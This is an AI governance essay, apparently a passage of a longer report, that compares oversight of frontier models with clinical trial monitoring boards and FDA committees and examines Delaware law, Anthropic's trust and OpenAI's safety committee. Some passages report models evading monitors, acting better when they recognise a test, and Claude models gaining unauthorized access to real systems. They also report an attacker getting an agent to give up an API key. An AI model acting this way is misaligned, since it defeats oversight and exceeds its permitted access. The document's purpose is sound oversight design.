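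Companies can contribute their expertise without setting the standards they are judged by. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes that companies pay for shared testing tools and lend staff to build them. Money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining what counts as safe, and separate institutions would carry out the evaluations.

The public may need that protection more than rivals do. A developer shut out by an unfair rule will notice and has the lawyers to challenge it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all preferred an easy test, none of them would have a reason to complain, and outsiders might not be able to tell that it was easy. Rubio-Licht notes that in September Elon Musk suggested having competitors, including several Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. Competitors would look harder for faults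 than colleagues on a committee could be expected to, but they might exaggerate what they found, and few developers would want to show an unreleased model to a competitor eager to copy it.

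## Using expert committees: trial monitoring boards and FDA advisers

In medicine, small groups of outside experts often judge products that could kill people. A data and safety monitoring board privately reviews the results of a clinical trial while it is still running and recommends whether it should continue. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses a product in public and usually votes on it before the agency decides. Both groups can only advise, not veto, but both have had a lot of influence. Unlike the companies in an industry body, their members should have no product to protect.

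### How a monitoring board works

A trial's sponsor is the organization responsible for it, often the company that makes the drug. In many large trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, and the sponsor does not see each group's results until the end. This keeps people's hopes from influencing the results, but it also means the people running the trial might not notice if the drug was causing deaths. The monitoring board sees each group's results as they come in.

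Outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees to monitor clinical trials in 1967. According to FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), they reasoned that someone had to watch the early results to keep patients safe, but that people closely involved in a trial might not judge those results objectively. The FDA requires a committee only for some emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. A newer draft, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), strongly recommends one whenever participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

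The sponsor and the board agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter lists the questions the board will answer, the recommendations it can make, when it meets, what data it receives and how many members must attend. Because the procedures are written in advance, nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Under the draft, the charter should also describe how the sponsor would tell the FDA, with reasons, if it removed a member or disbanded the board. A similar clause would strengthen METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

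The sponsor usually appoints the monitoring board's members. Most are doctors who know the disease or experts in running trials, at least one is a statistician, and the board for a high-risk trial may include an ethicist. Members can accept payment for their work on the board but should have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA advises against appointing doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial, or anyone with strong views about the drug. It also warns that defining independence too strictly could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with a sponsor before.

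Board meetings have an open part and a closed part. In the open part, the sponsor can discuss practical matters such as recruitment and missing data. Everyone then leaves except the board and an independent statistician, who presents the results for each group. A speaker at an FDA workshop described a trial of HA-1A, a sepsis treatment, in which the sponsor's vice president for research attended the closed session and saw interim results when about two-thirds of the data were in. A sponsor that knows the interim results can change its plans to favour its drug, and even if it doesn't, outsiders will find the final result harder to trust.

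### A stopping rule with numbers

A board that checks a trial's results several times has several chances to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the board checks the data five times at equal intervals. If it uses the usual 5% standard each time, the drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once.

Sponsors avoid this by setting stricter limits for the early looks, often using the O'Brien-Fleming rule. The rule sets limits on z, the difference between the two groups divided by the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). With five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the limit at look k is about 2.04 × √(5/k).

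The table applies the rule to an invented trial in which 1,000 new patients enter before each look, half of them get the drug, and 20% of those on placebo die.

| Look | Patients so far | Limit for z | Deaths on placebo | Most deaths on the drug that would still pass the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.56 | 100 | 48 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.23 | 200 | 145 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2.63 | 300 | 244 |
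| 4 | 4,000 | 2.28 | 400 | 343 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2.04 | 500 | 443 |

The rule requires roughly 55 fewer deaths in the drug group than in the placebo group at every look. To meet it, the drug would have to cut deaths by half at the first look, but by only 11% at the last. This lets a board stop the trial early if the drug works extremely well, but makes it hard to stop because of good early results that are due to chance.

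These limits apply to evidence of benefit. Boards usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm, and they can stop one that has little chance of showing an effect. A board doesn't have to stop a trial when the results pass a limit. If a drug seems to save lives but a worrying side effect has just appeared, the board may want more data before making a recommendation.

### Why sponsors follow advice they could reject

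The sponsor makes the final decision on whether to stop a trial. But sponsors nearly always do what the monitoring board recommends, partly because the board usually recommends continuing as planned, which the sponsor wants to do anyway.

When a board recommends stopping, the sponsor is in a weak position to argue because it has not seen the results for each group and it accepted the rules before anyone knew whom they would favour. Continuing would mean giving patients a drug that its own chosen experts considered too dangerous. The ethics committees that approved the trial could withdraw their approval, the FDA could halt the trial, and injured patients could sue. The sponsor must also investigate whether a safety recommendation reveals something it has to report to the FDA, which asks to be told about all such recommendations. Much of the board's influence depends on what these other parties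 can do, so a board advising an AI developer that had no other outside oversight would probably have less.

### How often the FDA rejects its advisers' votes

A 1972 law gave FDA advisory committees their current form. Their members are mostly medical and scientific experts, along with people who represent patients, consumers and industry. The agency writes the questions the committees consider. These usually include whether to approve the drug or whether its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The law requires the meetings to be open to the public, with rare exceptions.

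*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against its advisory committee 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than its advisers. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided, and more often about safety measures than about new approvals.

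*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) studied prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found less disagreement. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 committee votes, or 88%. It approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported but rejected only 40 of the 60 that they opposed. The FDA therefore appeared more permissive than its advisers, the opposite of the earlier finding.

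The results probably differ mainly because the teams tracked decisions for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the vote, while Daval and colleagues followed decisions until November 2022. After one year, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs that committees supported and 12% of those they opposed. Drugs approved after a negative vote typically took almost two years, by which time new evidence might have answered the committee's objections. The FDA seldom asked the committee to vote again, so it is unclear how many of these approvals the advisers would still have opposed.

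High agreement also doesn't prove that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advice may persuade the FDA, that advisers may predict what the agency was already going to do, or that the agency may organize committees to get the answer it wants. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Advice to restrict a product already on sale may have less effect. According to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, Zhang counted 27 meetings about safety actions. The FDA went against the committee after 13 of them, and in 12 of those cases it failed to take a recommended action within a year. But Daval and colleagues, who used a longer follow-up, found that the FDA agreed with 23 of 26 committee votes on safety. A safety measure for a frontier AI model would be nearly useless if it came after a year, because the model would probably be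 out of date.

### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019 after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In later data, one trial seemed to show a small benefit at a high dose, and the other showed none. The FDA took the drug to its advisory committee in November 2020. Ten of the eleven members voted against it, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

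The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which accepts an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was the drug's effect on amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brain. The committee had not voted on whether clearing plaques was a good enough reason to approve the drug. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who said it might be the worst FDA approval decision he could remember. He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

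The drug still reached the market, but the vote gave doctors and insurers a public reason to doubt it. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen abandoned it. But a public vote, like a critical report from an evaluator, helps only against harms that buyers can avoid by refusing the product.

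### How an agency can avoid unwelcome advice

An agency that dislikes its advisers can consult them less often. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021, Daval and colleagues report. In 2025 the agency's head of drug evaluation, George Tidmarsh, wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He considered them redundant and a lot of work, and preferred to ask committees about general issues, such as which outcomes a trial should measure. Critics replied that outside experts can raise questions that neither the company nor the FDA has considered. By September 2026 the FDA was recruiting new members and calling the committees a "cornerstone" of its work (FDA, 2026).

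The choice of members matters just as much, because a properly conducted vote gives little reassurance if the organizer could choose voters who already agreed. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favoured these products, and the panel included experts who promoted them, as Perrone (2026) had reported beforehand in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*.

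### A committee for frontier AI

An AI version could use a public panel for general questions and a private board for individual models. The public panel would decide what the thresholds mean, such as how many systems count as "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had to settle that question itself when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The panel could do this in public because it would not need to see an unreleased model.

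The private board would follow one developer's models from training to release. It might have seven members: one specialist each in biological weapons, cyberattacks and the control of AI agents, a statistician, someone who has recently trained large models elsewhere, an accident investigator and a member of the public. The developer would pay them a fixed fee and could not remove a member during a fixed term without giving its reasons to a government body such as CAISI.

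The board would need its own equivalent of the independent statistician. Embedded evaluators could do this job by running tests and preparing a report for the closed session. The report should include results from a version of the model without its trained refusals, to show what an attacker could do after getting past them. It should also cover how hard the testers tried, what the monitors missed, any incidents during internal use, and how the tested version differs from the one the developer plans to release. CTTI, an initiative that recommends good practice for clinical trials, wants monitoring boards to be able to request extra analyses. An AI board would need that right even more because its tests are less standardized.

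The charter would set triggers for board meetings before testing began. Unlike an FDA committee, the board would meet whenever a trigger was reached, whether or not anyone wanted its advice. The numbers below are only examples.

| Danger | Trigger for a board meeting |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model breaks into 3 of 10 hardened systems that the board chose and the developer did not know about |
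| Biological weapons | Novices with the model complete 20% more steps of a harmless substitute task than novices with only a search engine |
| Evading oversight | The model completes at least 1 of 300 sabotage tasks without detection |
| Internal use | The model enters any system that it had no permission to enter |

After a trigger is met, the board could recommend that the developer continue, pause, add a safeguard or restrict who can use the model. Astra, which sometimes evaded its monitors in tests, would probably have met the third trigger, but the board could still have supported its release.

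The figure of 300 is used because a model that evades detection in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of being caught every time. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But a developer whose model fails the test may adjust it and try again. If the adjustments achieve nothing, the chance of passing at least one of five such tests by luck is about 22%. To keep that chance at 5% over five tries, the board would have to require about 460 clean attempts in each test. As with the repeated looks at trial data, the charter should specify the number of tries in advance.

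### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A drug trial measures an outcome everyone agrees matters, such as whether patients survive. AI tests mostly use substitute measures. A model breaking into a test system is a warning sign, but nobody knows exactly how many real attacks would follow from a given score. The aducanumab dispute shows how hard it can be to agree on a decision based on a substitute measure. Writing a trigger of 3 systems out of 10 into a charter would not show that 3 is the right number.

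A trial also has a control group. Testers can copy this for some questions by giving the model to one group of novices and only a search engine to another. They can also compare a new model with those already available, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Fable 5. But nobody can compare how many disasters happen with and without a model, so a board would have to estimate the most serious risks without observing them.

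A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. The calculation above assumes that the 300 attempts resemble real ones. If they don't, running 3,000 would reduce the role of luck but would not correct the larger error. Records of the model's behavior while employees used it for real work might be more informative, because the model would have less reason to think someone was testing it. The board should therefore see those records as well as the test results.

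The developer also knows far more than a drug sponsor does. It built the model and has usually run its own tests, so it can dispute the board's reading of the evidence. It could even train a model to pass the tests it knows about. Evaluators can partly prevent this by keeping some tests secret and telling the developer only whether the model passed, though this makes it harder for the developer to fix any failures.

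A trial board usually has months or years of accumulating data to review, whereas a model can go to millions of people on its first day. The FDA's 2006 guidance notes that a board may have little effect on a short trial, and suggests planning pauses so that the board can review the data before more patients enrol. A developer could similarly release a model first to employees, then to a few thousand customers and then to everyone, with a review before each step. This would help the board find common faults and unauthorized actions by the model. It would help much less with finding criminal misuse, because the first few thousand customers would probably include few people who wanted to build a weapon.

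## Making outside authority legally binding on a company

To make an outsider's decisions binding, a developer has to give up some of the power that company law normally reserves for its directors. Later directors may cancel a promise to do this, or a court may refuse to enforce it.

### Why directors cannot simply promise to obey

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board of directors, unless the statute or the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation it files with the state to form the company) provides otherwise. Directors also owe fiduciary duties to act carefully and loyally for the company and its stockholders.

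Suppose a developer signs a contract not to release any model without an evaluator's approval, and two years later the evaluator blocks a model that the directors sincerely believe is safe. A stockholder, or the directors themselves if they wanted to escape the contract, could argue that the directors had no right to sign that decision away. The argument has some support in Delaware law. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that kept a newly elected board from making one kind of decision for just six months.

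Courts allow companies to restrict themselves in ordinary business deals. A bank can require a borrower to take on no other debt, because the restriction protects the loan. A nonprofit evaluator with a veto over releases has no loan to protect, so a judge might see the contract as an attempt to change who runs the company.

Even a valid contract may be hard to enforce. The usual remedy for a broken contract is compensation for the other side's loss, and an evaluator loses almost nothing if the company releases a model without its approval. The contract could fix a large payment in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss. To keep the model off the market, the evaluator would need to get a court order before the release.

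### The Moelis case

The leading recent case on these limits concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, the bank signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, just before its stock market listing in 2014. The agreement required the board to get his consent for 18 kinds of decision, including the annual budget and the appointment of senior executives, and gave him considerable control over who sat on the board.

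A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued almost nine years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that most of the disputed terms violated section 141(a) because they substantially limited the directors' ability to use their own best judgement, and struck them down. But the court also recognized that the same terms would have survived in the bank's charter, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains. Section 141(a) makes an exception for the charter, which investors can read before they buy shares and which the board normally cannot change without a stockholder vote.

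The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on 20 January 2026, ruling that the pension fund had waited too long (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Void terms never have any legal effect, and a stockholder can challenge them at any time. The court decided that these terms were at most voidable, meaning that they stood until somebody challenged them successfully. According to Governance Intelligence, the time to challenge the agreement itself began in 2014, when the bank signed and disclosed it, and the court used Delaware's three-year limit for lawsuits as its guide.

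Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure Not Policy* notes that the court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a). A developer that granted a veto by contract and published it would probably be fairly safe from this kind of challenge after three years. But the ruling dealt with a challenge to the whole agreement, so a stockholder who lost money when an evaluator blocked a particular model might still be able to challenge that use of the veto.

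### What section 122(18) permits

The Chancery decision alarmed the many companies that had agreements like the one at Moelis. Within months, Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the statute, effective 1 August 2024. The section authorizes the kind of agreement the court had struck down, but it does not apply to lawsuits that were already pending (DLA Piper (2026)). A company can now agree by contract not to take certain actions, or not to take them without someone's consent, despite section 141(a).

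The contract has to be with a current or prospective stockholder, or someone who owns shares through another person, so an evaluator without any shares does not qualify. This conflicts with one of Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators, which is that they should not hold equity in the company. The statute lets a contract require the consent of "persons or bodies" and does not appear to limit these to stockholders, so an investor could sign the contract and name the evaluator as the body that must consent. Or the company could give the evaluator a special share that pays no dividends and has no claim on the company's value.

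The contract still has other limits. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains that it can include only terms that the company could lawfully have put in its charter, and that it cannot break other mandatory rules of Delaware law. It also cannot contradict the company's actual charter. Directors keep their fiduciary duties when they sign the contract and carry it out, so a stockholder could still accuse them of disloyalty. The parties can also change the contract whenever they both agree, and an investor who signed it to protect the public might agree to weaken it after the company's value had risen sharply.

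### How hard each tool is to undo

The table lists several other ways to legally bind a company, roughly from easiest to hardest for a developer to undo.

| Tool | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The company, at any time | Nobody, unless a law requires the company to follow it |
| Contract | Both parties together, or the company alone if it breaks the contract and accepts the consequences | The other party |
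| Public benefit corporation status | The board and a majority of stockholder votes | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| Charter provision | The board and a majority of stockholder votes, or more if the charter requires it | Stockholders |
| Special share | The board, the stockholders and usually the holder of the share | The holder |
| Trust that owns a special share | Whoever the trust's own terms allow | The trustees and anyone else the terms name |
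| Regulatory order or undertaking | The regulator or a court | The regulator |

A special share is harder to undo than an ordinary charter provision because Delaware law gives each class of stock a separate vote on changes that would harm its rights. If an evaluator held the only share of its class, the company would need the evaluator's consent to weaken the share's powers. A trust can add trustees whose job is to use the share well, but it also adds a weakness if its terms let someone else dismiss them.

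A company can't easily undo a regulatory order, but the government sometimes can. It lifted the order against Fable 5 after 18 days.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it does much less to force them to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that public benefit corporation status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders.

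Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, stockholders can sue only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would allow far more stockholders to sue. But even a stockholder who can sue is likely to lose. The directors win if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some sensible person could have approved. A decision to release a model after mixed test results would normally meet that standard.

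### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought public benefit status was not enough on its own. The trust is supposed to have five trustees but had four in October 2026. They are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization. They own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026). They also choose their own successors.

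According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, the trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special Class T share. The share has no economic rights and no vote on other stockholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the share never expires.

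The seven founders control most other votes through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the voting power on general matters and in elections for the remaining directors. Investors who bought ordinary shares when the company listed on 19 November hold the other 49.9%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the ordinary stockholders' vote. The Class F share disappears if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days.

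The trustees cannot veto a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. If Anthropic were about to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, they could ask their directors to stop it and replace any who refused. This could change the company's direction over a year or two, but it may be too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

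The trust may have some more direct powers. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force in early October required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to stop the transfer through their directors. This helps protect against a sale of the model's weights but gives the trust no say over ordinary releases.

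### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's majority on the board is narrower than it looks. It elects four of the seven directors, but it does not have full control over one of those seats. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees (凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026)). One of the founders, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

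If the director in this seat sided with the three directors elected by the founders, the four of them could vote to release a disputed model. The trust could try to replace that director, but the committee could object and the employees could vote to keep the director. If they did, the founders' side would keep its majority. Mowshowitz (2026) probably has this in mind when he writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

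Employees might be a good safeguard, since many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But they also own shares, and a delayed release could cost them money, so it is unclear how they would vote.

For much of 2026, directors chosen by the trust did not make up a majority of the board. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May, and the board still had a vacancy at the end of October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so a power that looks strong on paper also depends on its holders using it promptly.

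Anthropic's stockholders may be able to remove its Long-Term Benefit Trust altogether. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not said how large these had to be, and the article raised the possibility that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might be enough. Even if the stockholders never used this power, the trustees might avoid decisions that could provoke them. One commenter objected to the word "powerless" and compared the trust to a president, whose veto still matters even though Congress can override it, but others defended the word.

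The charter that loops read contained no such override, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He concluded that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

The listing changed who might use such a power. Amazon and Google now mainly hold non-voting shares, while the founders have just over half of the votes. If the trust agreement required two-thirds of all votes to remove the trust, and counted the founders' special share, outside investors could not remove it without the founders. The founders, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, could remove it with about a third of the remaining votes, and the votes from their own ordinary shares would count toward that third.

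Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thinks the stockholders' power to end the trust improves the arrangement. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he expects trustees to push the company in a certain direction but back off if investors strongly oppose their plans. That restraint may be sensible for general questions about the company's mission, but it would be a serious flaw in a veto over dangerous models, which has to work when a lot of money is at stake. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after the company missed a revenue target.

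### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI has a body with direct authority over releases. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business from the start, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. It completed the change in October 2025 after giving them several undertakings:

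- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
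- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The committee therefore has a real veto, which Anthropic's trustees lack. The veto also has stronger legal support than a contract with an evaluator, because OpenAI cannot cancel the undertakings on its own and two public officials can go to court to enforce them. The rule about stockholders' interests also matters, because a director of an ordinary company who blocked a profitable model would have to defend the decision as good for stockholders in the long run.

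The committee's independence is much weaker than its powers. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. He doubts that these directors are any more constrained than those who dismissed Altman in 2023. A committee member who also helps run the business may find it hard to stop a product it needs. The company also releases the model unless the committee acts, so members who hesitate in effect approve the release.

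The attorneys general could also agree to change the undertakings. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes on the grounds that its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price. But OpenAI would have to persuade two elected officials, or their successors, and could not do it quietly.

### When a valid power fails anyway

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 had clear legal authority to do so. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and no clause in a charter can force employees to stay. Investors also put the board under great pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

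Vetoing one model's release may be easier to defend than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees would keep their jobs and their leader, and the company could release the model later. But the reviewer would need to explain its reasons quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid, which gave employees and investors little reason to support the decision.

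Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can get around a body it cannot dismiss. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew an Israeli company's licence to sell the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever shares. Unilever then gave the Israeli company a permanent right to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its whole ice cream business.

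A developer could use similar methods against a reviewer, such as licensing a blocked model to a partner or moving the weights to a subsidiary that never signed the agreement. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, found only three companies that had ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three arrangements broke down under pressure, and Anthropic's has not faced a serious test. Three cases are too few to show how often such arrangements fail, but both failures came from something the documents did not cover.

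### Clauses for a binding veto

A developer that wanted an outside veto to survive a serious dispute should put it in the charter, where section 141(a) expressly allows limits on the board. The charter, or a document that it protects, would need these clauses:

- The company may not release a covered model or begin using it internally without the reviewer's written consent, and silence counts as a refusal. The directors still make the decision. If the reviewer took over the decision completely, it might also take on the directors' duties to stockholders.
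- The reviewer holds a special share with no economic rights, and nobody can change the veto without the reviewer's consent. This includes changes made through a merger or a move to another state.
- The veto also covers subsidiaries, licensees and anyone who receives the model's weights.
- The company must supply the evidence that the reviewer asks for, and the reviewer may refuse consent if evidence is missing.
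- Reviewers serve fixed terms, and the company can remove them only for misconduct or inability to do the job. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, recommends protection of this kind for safety teams inside developers, with the board confirming appointments so that the chief executive does not control them.
- The company sets aside money for several years of reviews in advance. Caputo suggests a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.
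- If anyone can override the veto, the charter says who, by what majority and with how many days' public notice before the release.
- The reviewer can ask the Court of Chancery to order the company to hold a model back, without having to prove a financial loss.
- A public official, such as a state attorney general, can enforce the veto if the reviewer does not. The company would have to arrange this through an undertaking or a statute, because a charter alone cannot give an official new powers.

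Anthropic's founders could supply the stockholder majority for most of these changes on their own, though the board would have to propose them and the trust or the employees might also have a vote. Adding the veto would have been easier before the listing, when investors could have considered it in deciding what to pay for the shares. If the company added it now, some investors who had already bought shares would probably sue.

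## Letting reviewers see enough without leaking secrets

A reviewer with a veto needs to see whatever evidence the decision depends on, and developers may find this the most alarming part of the arrangement. A competitor that learned the developer's training methods could skip months of expensive research. A thief who copied the weights would have the model and could remove its safeguards. Test results can be dangerous too, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a hardened system is partly a guide to doing it. Reviewers would also learn about unannounced products, and a leak of any of this information could not be undone.

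Each additional person who knows a secret might reveal it through carelessness, for money or under pressure from a foreign government. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who works with several developers could also carry know-how from one to another. METR has worked with at least four competing developers, and even a well-chosen question could inadvertently reveal to one of them what another had tried.

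Extra copies of a secret can increase the risk of a leak more than extra readers do, as an example with invented numbers suggests. Suppose 1,000 employees can read a document, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Six evaluators who read it on the company's computers add only about 0.05 percentage points. But if they copy it to their own servers, and those servers have a 2% chance of a breach, the total rises to about 11.4%. Six more readers would matter much more for a secret that only 20 employees know, because they would increase the number of possible leakers by 30%.

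### Attacks on METR in 2026

Attackers already target reviewers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and got an agent to hand over its API key, the credential that lets software use a model. The key worked only for public models, but over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing.

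In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it held some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had read any non-public data.

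METR keeps its most sensitive information, such as details of training processes, behind stricter barriers, and it believes the attackers got none of it. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. Still, METR made two fairly basic mistakes in three months, even though its work involves handling developers' secrets. A small nonprofit will struggle to match the security of the companies it reviews, which is a good argument for keeping the secrets on the companies' own systems and having reviewers work there.

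A reviewer's systems can also let a model reach computers outside the test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in three incidents Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside organization's test environment was misconfigured. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure the models' capabilities.

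### Matching access to the decision

Reviewers can assess some decisions without seeing all of a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Black-box access lets a reviewer send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and lets the reviewer fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

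The paper combines these into three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it fits | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | Whether basic testing reveals a danger or a weak safeguard |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large gain in abilities | Whether targeted testing can bring out particular dangerous abilities |
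| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results | The most accurate estimate of the risk, including abilities that ordinary prompts miss |

A reviewer at AL1 finding nothing is fairly weak evidence that a powerful model is safe, because the developer's filters may have hidden an ability that a determined attacker could reach. Even black-box testing becomes more informative if the developer supplies a version of the model without refusals, because the reviewer can then tell whether the model lacks an ability or only refuses to use it.

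A veto makes the release depend on the reviewer's results, so it calls for AL3, and a developer that grants one cannot reasonably offer only AL1.

Deeper access is risky because a skilled reviewer can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and one who can fine-tune the model may learn how to remove its safeguards. A developer can provide white-box access without handing over the weights by keeping them on its own servers and running an interface through which reviewers request activations or order fine-tuning runs. This protects the weights fairly well, but reviewers still learn a good deal about the model.

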